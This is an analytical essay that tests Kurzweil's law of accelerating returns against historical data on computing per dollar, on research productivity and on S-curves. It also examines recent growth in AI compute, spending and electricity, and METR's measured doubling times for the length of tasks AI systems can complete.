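The doubling time in this formula falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He forecast that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049.

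Kurzweil's best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger with machines, concern abilities and not only hardware. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that the merger will multiply human intelligence a billionfold. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The formula can't produce either date without a further assumption about software, and Kurzweil agrees that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient.

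Kurzweil also extends the law from computing to all technology. His examples include DNA sequencing, data transmission and miniaturization, and he has made a similar forecast for solar power. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

### Doubling times in the data

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In the mid-1970s he lengthened the doubling time to two years, which became the usual form of Moore's law. Kurzweil prefers to measure computing power per dollar rather than components per chip, because it also includes improvements in computer design.

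The economist William Nordhaus assembled a longer record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices with a person calculating by hand. His unit is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He judged early machines by how fast they added, since most could do little else, and later ones by broader tests. Computers now perform between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times better than manual calculation, depending on the standard, and growth accelerated sharply around the Second World War. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2001), puts the gain in the century before the war at perhaps tenfold. From 1940 to 2001, computer power grew by 55 percent a year.

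*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022 by matching processors' test scores with their prices. Until about 2004, engineers could put more transistors on a chip of a given size without increasing its power consumption. After that, heat stopped them from running chips at ever higher speeds, so they put several processors on one chip. This helps with work that a computer can split into parts, but much less with a single task. Graphics chips take this approach furthest, performing many calculations in parallel, and AI developers now depend on them and similar chips.

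The most recent figures come from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. The performance that an average dollar bought grew by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives this rate. (The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows much faster, because companies also spend more.)

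The table converts all these rates into doubling times and sets them beside the average for the same years in Kurzweil's formula.

| Period | Quantity | Source | Doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century before the Second World War | Computing efficiency | Nordhaus | about 30 | 3.2 (from 1900) |
| 1940–2001 | Computer power | Nordhaus | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2000–2005 | Ordinary processors, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 1.5 | 1.2 |
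| 2005–2015 | Ordinary processors, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Ordinary processors, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 21 | 1.0 |
| 2006–2015 | Graphics chips, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | Graphics chips, per dollar | Coyle and Hampton | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, per dollar | Epoch AI | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The doubling time of computing power per dollar fell sharply around the Second World War. It then averaged 1.6 years for six decades, before lengthening after 2005 and again after 2015. Kurzweil's formula closely matches the average for 1940 to 2001 but is far off before and after. Part of the gap before 1940 may arise because Nordhaus counts labour costs as well as the cost of the machine.

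The 21-year figure overstates the recent slowdown. It averages four tests, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015. On the two tests where parallel processing improves results, performance per dollar doubled every six or seven years. Buyers also moved to other chips. Coyle and Hampton's combined index doubles every 3.6 years between 2015 and 2022 if graphics chips made up half of all use by 2022, and every 16 years if they made up only 5 percent.

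The last two rows measure different things, so the drop in doubling time from 3.7 years to 1.7 does not necessarily mean that growth has accelerated again. Coyle and Hampton rate graphics chips by their speed with 32-bit numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that AI training typically uses less precise numbers, which chips process faster. For AI chips alone, the rate seems to have been steady. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, according to Epoch AI, which also works out to a doubling about every 1.7 years. Over shorter periods, growth is uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

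IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are almost unfalsifiable, but his forecast for computing is precise enough to check. At the end of 2025, a thousand dollars' worth of AI chips performed about $1.75 \times 10^{14}$ calculations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil expected for 2023, and inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two of the gap. At the current doubling time, the computing power he estimated for one human brain will cost a thousand dollars in about 2037, the year he expected it to cost one cent.

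*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides statistical support for a shrinking doubling time. Nagy and colleagues studied six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six they could reject exponential growth, but not growth with ever shorter doubling times. This is good evidence that no single exponential fits the whole period, but weaker evidence for continuous acceleration, because a single break like the one Nordhaus found would also rule out a constant doubling time. The data came from a collection published in 2006, too early to show much of the slowdown, and Nagy and colleagues questioned whether the trends were sustainable.

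### The effort behind each doubling

Even when a doubling time holds steady, the work needed to keep it steady may be growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two numbers:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

If research productivity falls as fast as the number of researchers rises, the growth rate stays the same, and a chart of the technology alone doesn't show the fall in productivity. This happened with Moore's law, where doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), citing an earlier version of the paper, reported that research productivity in the industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year.

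A rough calculation shows how much the extra researchers mattered. If chip density doubles every two years and each doubling takes 15 percent more research than the last, the research needed grows about 18-fold over 21 doublings, as it did in reality. If the number of researchers had stayed at its original level, the tenth doubling would have taken seven years and the twentieth almost thirty, so chip density would have fallen behind its exponential trend long ago.

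Bloom and colleagues' finding fits poorly with Kurzweil's model. The model assumes that knowledge improves computers at the same rate however good they already are, so more resources should mean faster doublings. There were far more chip designers than in the 1970s, and they had far better computers to design with, but chip density kept doubling at about the same pace.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling is a far larger step in absolute terms, and it is unsurprising that it takes more people. According to the comment, there is no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't make extrapolation any safer. If exponential growth is not the normal case, the trend has lasted fifty years because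 the industry kept adding researchers, and it can't keep adding human researchers forever.

### S-curves stacked on S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist who uses S-curves for forecasting, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an endless exponential. He argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially eventually turns out to follow an S-curve. For example, rabbits in a new country multiply until they run out of food.

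Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new curve starts where the old one flattens, so overall growth remains exponential. This had already happened four times in computing by 2001, when he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 because the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, and thought the physical limits of computing as a whole were more than a century away.

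Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity*, grants that S-curves follow one another but says that periods of slow growth separate them. The record since 2005 partly supports both him and Kurzweil. As improvement in ordinary processors slowed, graphics chips took over much of the work, so a new approach did arrive, although not the one Kurzweil had named. But graphics chips improved more slowly than ordinary processors had in the early 2000s, and their improvement also slowed after 2015. Kurzweil's argument requires each new paradigm to arrive on time and to grow faster than the last. His model does not guarantee a fifth succession, although the four earlier ones are encouraging.

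### Why early data hide the ceiling

The dispute between Modis and Kurzweil is hard to settle because the data usually don't show where the ceiling is. For example, suppose two quantities both start at 1, at first double every two years, and follow S-curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 10 million. Their early values would be nearly the same.

| Year | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
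| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 12 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| 16 | 250 | 256 |
| 20 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 24 | 2,906 | 4,094 |
| 30 | 7,662 | 32,661 |
| 40 | 9,906 | 949,060 |

After twelve years and six doublings, the two quantities are less than 1 percent apart, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand. Few measurements of technology are exact enough to tell them apart. Nordhaus's estimates of total progress, for example, differ from one another by a factor of 45.

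An S-curve fitted to the first twelve years will still have a ceiling, but errors in the data will mostly determine it. Suppose the true ceiling is 10 million and the measurement in year 12 is 5 percent too low, at 60.8. An S-curve with the right starting point and initial growth rate passes through 60.8 only if its ceiling is about 1,200. If the measurement is 5 percent too high, no such S-curve fits, and the growth looks faster than exponential. In practice the initial growth rate is also uncertain, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate.

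An S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a fraction roughly equal to the share of its ceiling that it has reached. Data with errors of 10 percent therefore can't reveal a ceiling until the quantity has reached about a tenth of it. This helps to explain Modis's claim that only a factor of ten remains after Kurzweil's "knee", which Modis takes to be the point where the S-curve starts to depart from the exponential. The shape of the curve doesn't determine when the knee occurs, however. If it had come in 2005, when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, the performance per dollar of graphics chips should have had room to rise only about tenfold. By Coyle and Hampton's rates, it rose about 70-fold between 2006 and 2022.

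Understanding how a technology works is a better way to predict its limits than extrapolating its growth curve. Kurzweil used the size of atoms to estimate when Moore's law would end, and engineers foresaw that heat would limit processor speed without fitting a curve. But this reasoning applies only to the limits of one design, and can't establish whether a different design will get around them.

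### Hardware without software

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They accepted that hardware might keep improving but doubted that software would keep up. AI Impacts' summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain by 2045, because they still knew little about it and progress would have to speed up enormously. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress instead, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated it turns out to be and the harder it becomes to learn more.

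In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) replied that Allen had apparently not read his 2005 book, which he had written to address such criticisms, including the claim that software was "stuck in the mud". He had already conceded in Edge's *The Singularity* that people doubted the software more than the hardware. His plan was to scan the brain in ever finer detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and to copy its methods. He told Allen that AI researchers didn't need a complete copy, only biologically inspired methods that would speed up work they had so far done with little insight from the brain. Al Fin (2011), a blogger who quotes the reply, found the reasoning too easy, since Kurzweil seemed to infer that all future problems will be solved because past ones were.

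Software has since improved faster than hardware, at least by one measure. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms contribute about a factor of three, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this estimate alongside two similar ones. The performance per dollar of AI chips rises by a factor of only about 1.5 each year. This is strong evidence that software doesn't stand still, but it doesn't fully answer Allen and Greaves, because it measures how fast an existing ability becomes cheaper, and they asked how long it would take to reach a new one.

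Neither side foresaw the route very well. Developers built today's language models mainly by training large networks on text, without a detailed understanding of the brain. This approach is closest to the option of building something from scratch, and slowing neuroscience would not necessarily slow it. Kurzweil was right that borrowing roughly from biology could achieve a lot, but the brain scans he had relied on played little part.

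### From computing to all of technology

The broadest part of Kurzweil's law has the weakest evidence. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson remarks that Kurzweil sees exponential curves everywhere, from brain imaging and DNA sequencing to economic output and the number of mobile phones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes a popular book that claims medicine is on an exponential path because almost every part of it is now an information technology. The institute agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common, but cheaper genome sequencing doesn't shorten a five-year drug trial.

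Kurzweil can't measure "progress" the way he measures calculations per dollar, so he bases his countdown to the singularity on the shrinking gaps between major events, as in the chart that he and Kelly argued over. Modis compiled the "canonical milestones" in a similar chart from thirteen sources, including himself, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*.

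Modis (2005), in *The Singularity Myth*, nevertheless accuses Kurzweil of neglecting precise definitions, checks on the data and estimates of uncertainty. Milestone lists suffer from all three problems. Their compilers decide what counts as a milestone, and recent events come to mind more easily than remote ones, so the gaps between milestones would tend to shrink towards the present no matter when someone drew up the list. The thirteen lists are also not independent measurements, because their compilers learned much the same history and the person who merged the lists had written one of them.

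In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later used the milestones to test exponential growth against an S-curve. He reports that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. An S-curve puts the next one around 2033. His test has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart, since someone who counts the smartphone or deep learning as a milestone will get a different result.

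Productivity is a less subjective measure. If cheaper computing sped up technology in general, output per hour of work should have grown faster as computing became cheaper. Coyle and Hampton point out that productivity growth has slowed in many countries since the mid-2000s, while the cost of computing kept falling. In Britain, productivity growth more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019 even within the information and communication industry. Coyle and Hampton conclude that a shortage of computing power is not holding productivity back. Firms also have to train people, invest in other things and reorganize their work before they can use computing power well, and cheaper chips do not lower those costs.

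## Computing capacity for AI

AI compute, the computing capacity available for training and running AI systems, has lately grown about 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from companies spending far more. How long capacity can keep doubling therefore depends on budgets, factories and power stations as well as chip design.

### What each series measures

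Most of the data come from Epoch AI, a research institute. It estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, and tracks data centres using satellite images and permits. It publishes several growth rates for compute, which measure different quantities.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For notable AI models, it has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five months to perform that many. The data have become less reliable because companies now reveal little about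 their best models. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and its training run was still the largest known in spring 2026, when the trend implied one about three times as large. Companies may well have carried out larger runs without announcing them.

Chip sales show how much computing capacity the whole industry adds each quarter. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. One of Google's TPU v7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

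Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running, since buyers need time to install chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that an earlier count of 15 million implied a power draw of over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That figure excludes the extra power that servers and buildings consume. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares the power capacity of AI worldwide with the peak demand of New York State.

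The last two series track the largest single data centre. In Epoch AI's timeline, the record rises from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in July 2026. Both sites belong to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, computing capacity at the record site doubles every seven months and power capacity every ten. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips are more efficient, with work per watt rising about 1.4-fold each year.

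| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | since 2010 | 4.1-fold | 6 |
| Training compute, leading language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 |
| Leading AI supercomputers, performance | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 |
| Largest data centre, computing capacity | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 |
| Largest data centre, power | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold | 10 |
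| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 |
| AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 |
| Total stock of AI chips | 2025 | 3-fold | 8 |
| Total stock of AI chips | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 |

Extrapolating from the supercomputer data would have underestimated the July 2026 record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 had 200,000 in February 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year from then gives only about 700,000 by July 2026.

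### More chips, faster chips, longer runs

The 2.5-fold annual growth of leading supercomputers comes from more chips and faster chips. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips rose 1.6-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 1.6 for faster chips. Training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, so a third factor of about 1.6 must come from elsewhere, mainly longer training runs and better use of each machine. This division is rough because the three factors don't cover exactly the same years.

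Of the sources of growth in AI training compute, longer training runs will reach their limit first. If a three-month run lengthened 1.6-fold each year, it would last more than two and a half years after five years of growth. A rival could start later than a run that long, use chips that do twice as much computation per dollar, and finish sooner.

Faster chips also cost more each, so the number of chips understates how much of the growth in computing capacity came from higher spending. The purchase cost of leading supercomputers doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounted for about 70 percent of the doublings in performance. The same calculation can be done for the whole industry using Epoch AI's table of quarterly spending on chips. In constant dollars, spending was about 39 billion in 2023,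 120 billion in 2024 and 196 billion in 2025.

| Change | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Both years | 5.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 11.8-fold |

The computing power bought each year doubled about 3.6 times between 2023 and 2025. Higher spending accounted for most of that growth, about 2.3 doublings, but its contribution is shrinking. About three quarters of the contribution from better chips came in 2025, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and that year better chips added more computing power than higher spending did.

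### From seven months to nine

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and was doubling every seven months. This rate describes additions to capacity, although the wording suggests the total stock, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the chips sold in each quarter. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You gave a lower rate for the same quantity, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Epoch AI adds that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip.

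One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth multiplies additions by 37.5, an average of about 3.3-fold a year, which matches the seven-month doubling time. That doubling time averaged a surge, in which additions doubled in less than five months, and the slower growth after it. Growth had already fallen below the average rate about two years before Epoch AI published the figure.

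The January figure may also be slightly too high because Epoch AI's table omits sales by AMD, Huawei and Amazon before 2024, which makes growth look faster when they are added. Epoch AI expected the effect to be minimal because these makers accounted for less than a tenth of production, but in its table they supply about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024.

Growth in the stock of computing capacity slows some time after growth in additions does. If additions grow at a steady rate, the stock soon grows at that rate too. When growth in additions slows after a surge, the stock keeps growing faster than additions for a while, because chips bought before the surge make up so little of it. In 2025, for example, the stock tripled while additions grew 2.7-fold. Growth was slower over a longer period, with the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips rising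 2.3-fold a year from 2019 in an older Epoch AI series.

By the end of 2023, the doubling time of AI computing capacity had been shrinking fast, as super-exponential growth requires, but it then lengthened again. It is unclear whether it is still lengthening. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but the effect isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

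### Which operations to count

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, which is the wrong measure for some work. When an AI agent carries out a long task, at every step it must consult a long record of what it has read and done. Memory and the connections between chips then matter as much as arithmetic. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, rates chips by how much of this work they can do. By this measure, the capacity of all chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, a doubling time of five and a half months. Their capacity in peak 8-bit operations rose 2.6-fold, a doubling time of nearly nine months.

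*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report, describes Li's index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once if each comes with 262,000 tokens of stored text and about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, one Nvidia GB300 matches eight H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak operations. Blackwell-generation chips make up half of the world's peak capacity but 73 percent of its capacity for running agents.

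The higher figure is probably closer to what matters for people who run agents, but it's a poor basis for extrapolation. It depends on one model workload, and in a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. A large part of the gain also came from a single change of chip generation, and the next change, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, should bring a factor of about 2.2 rather than eight. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Additions are therefore growing more slowly than the stock, which can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year unless additions speed up.

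### How many doublings of spending are left

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Three more doublings would raise the share to 11 percent, and a fourth would raise it to 22 percent, more than all private investment in the United States, including factories and houses. After six doublings it would be 90 percent, so a seventh is impossible.

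Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, has been growing by about 70 percent a year. If that continues and the economy grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, this spending would double as a share of GDP every 17 months and reach 22 percent around the end of 2031.

Estimates of the present share vary with what people count. *America's $1T AI Gamble* (Apricitas, 2026) gives 3.5 percent of US GDP, but includes all investment in software, much of which has little to do with AI. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026, equal to about 3 percent of US GDP or almost 1 percent of world output. The choice of definition shifts the date by only about two years, because growing from 1.4 to 3.5 percent takes one and a third doublings at the current pace.

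Even a forecast of a record boom in AI infrastructure implies that exponential growth in spending is nearly over. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh estimates in a Brookings paper that investment will total 10.3 trillion dollars from 2025 to 2032, as Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* reports. That is 3.6 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than in two earlier American infrastructure booms, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). But it averages 1.3 trillion dollars a year, not much more than the roughly 1 trillion that Epoch AI expects worldwide in 2026.

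Companies could run short of cash sooner. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. Growth can continue with outside funding, as it long has for railways and power companies, but lenders have to expect the investments to be profitable.

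Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI argues from the case of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and the company's finances make that plausible. Its annualized revenue rose from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly neared 45 billion by May. In the third quarter it spent almost 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure, which its sales alone could roughly cover. Customers are also competing for capacity. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

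Hutcheson's conclusion concerns the immediate future, and Anthropic is an extreme case. Part of its growth comes from taking a larger share of existing capacity, which the industry as a whole can't do. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. If the world's compute instead grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate measured since, two companies that started at 20 percent would use all of it in under four years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

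To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to multiply capital spending by about 2.7 each year, even if chips kept improving at the current rate. Starting from a trillion dollars in 2027, spending would pass 7 trillion in 2029 and 19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to "dramatically accelerate economic growth".

People who expect a singularity predict exactly this acceleration, so the limit won't persuade them. But if the compute trend can continue only once AI has transformed the economy, the trend isn't evidence that AI will do so. AI's effects on overall productivity appear small so far, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper based mostly on work completed in June 2026.

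### Chips, memory and power

The supply of chips also limits how much computing capacity money can buy. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom relied on existing manufacturing capacity. When ChatGPT appeared, the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and factories could switch to AI chips quite easily. Manufacturers can redirect existing factories only once, however, and building new ones takes years. The essay's claim that AI capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, in which Nvidia's sales in the first quarter of 2022 alone exceed a thousandth of the present stock, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure.

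Memory is already scarce. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for direct inputs to data centres, such as memory chips. Inc. Russia reports that the memory maker Micron expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and 2028, and that manufacturers are prioritising the fast memory that AI chips use. Higher memory prices mean each dollar buys less computing, so a shortage slows both growth in the number of chips and improvement in performance per dollar.

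Companies' plans for their largest sites suggest slower growth. After Colossus 2, the next record in Epoch AI's timeline is a Google site with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, followed by QTS Cedar Rapids with 3.5 million in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028. These plans give a doubling time of about ten months, whereas a doubling time of seven months would bring the record to about 6.5 million by January 2028. An unannounced project could still beat the planned sites, since the largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, but it would have to start soon.

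Electricity sets a more distant limit. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips do 1.4 times as much computation per watt each year, power demand grows 1.8-fold a year. Starting from about 30 gigawatts, roughly New York State's peak demand, in about eight years AI would use as much electricity as the world now generates. Local shortages of grid connections and generating equipment would limit growth much earlier.

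### Growth without more spending

Total computing capacity would keep growing even if spending stopped rising, because companies would keep buying chips with the same budget and each year's chips would offer more performance per dollar. The table shows how the total stock would grow if spending held steady after a year in which the stock grew 2.6-fold, and performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year. The figures do not account for the retirement of old chips.

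| Years from now | Stock if spending stays flat | Growth in that year | Stock if additions keep growing 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.6-fold | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9-fold | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.7-fold | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 1.6-fold | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.5-fold | 100 |

If spending stayed flat, the doubling time of the stock would lengthen from about nine months towards 1.7 years, the time performance per dollar takes to double. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that cost-effectiveness has historically improved by only about 30 percent a year, and at that rate the doubling time would approach 2.6 years. The thirteenfold increase in the second column takes five years, whereas it would take less than three on the present trend.

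## The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

Faster growth in computing capacity brings a singularity closer only if it makes AI systems more capable. The measure of capability that people extrapolate most often is the task horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI system's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by the time a skilled human needs for the task. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart of these horizons as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

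### How METR measures a horizon

METR's January 2026 test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal that a program can check. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. When it has no reliable timing, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each AI model attempts each task six times.

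METR fits a curve to the results. It gives the probability $P$ that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The 50 percent horizon is $h$, because $P$ is one half when $t = h$. The number $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, the task length at which $P$ is 80 percent.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work alone, as the Rational Optimist Society did with its figure of 36 seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are those of newcomers, and someone who already knew the project would need less.

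*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons for models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The table adds one model from METR's January data and three later models.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
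| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

### One dataset, three doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time for task length at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If growth had been exponential throughout, the three figures would be roughly equal. The acceleration is visible on a chart that starts in 2019 but not on one that starts in 2024, where growth looks like a steady exponential.

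A single speed-up would produce much the same doubling times as 196, 131 and 89 days, so these figures don't show that growth sped up repeatedly. If a horizon doubled once a year from 2019 through 2023, then every 89 days in 2024 and 2025, its average doubling time would be 194 days counted from 2019, 119 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, tested for hyperbolic growth. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbola for models released between 2019 and March 2025. That period includes little more than a year of the faster growth, so the test can't rule out later acceleration.

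The doubling times also depend on the tasks used. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and changed its test software. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 as a result. The estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Both fell by about a fifth, mainly because the test had changed. The series since 2019 combines results from both versions of the test.

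Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the January data, and the table projects that horizon two years ahead, to late 2027.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Projected horizon | In 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 13-fold | 70 hours | under 2 |
| 131 days | 48-fold | 254 hours | about 6 |
| 89 days | 295-fold | 1,570 hours | about 39 |

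The slowest and fastest projections differ by a factor of 22, and they come from the same dataset.

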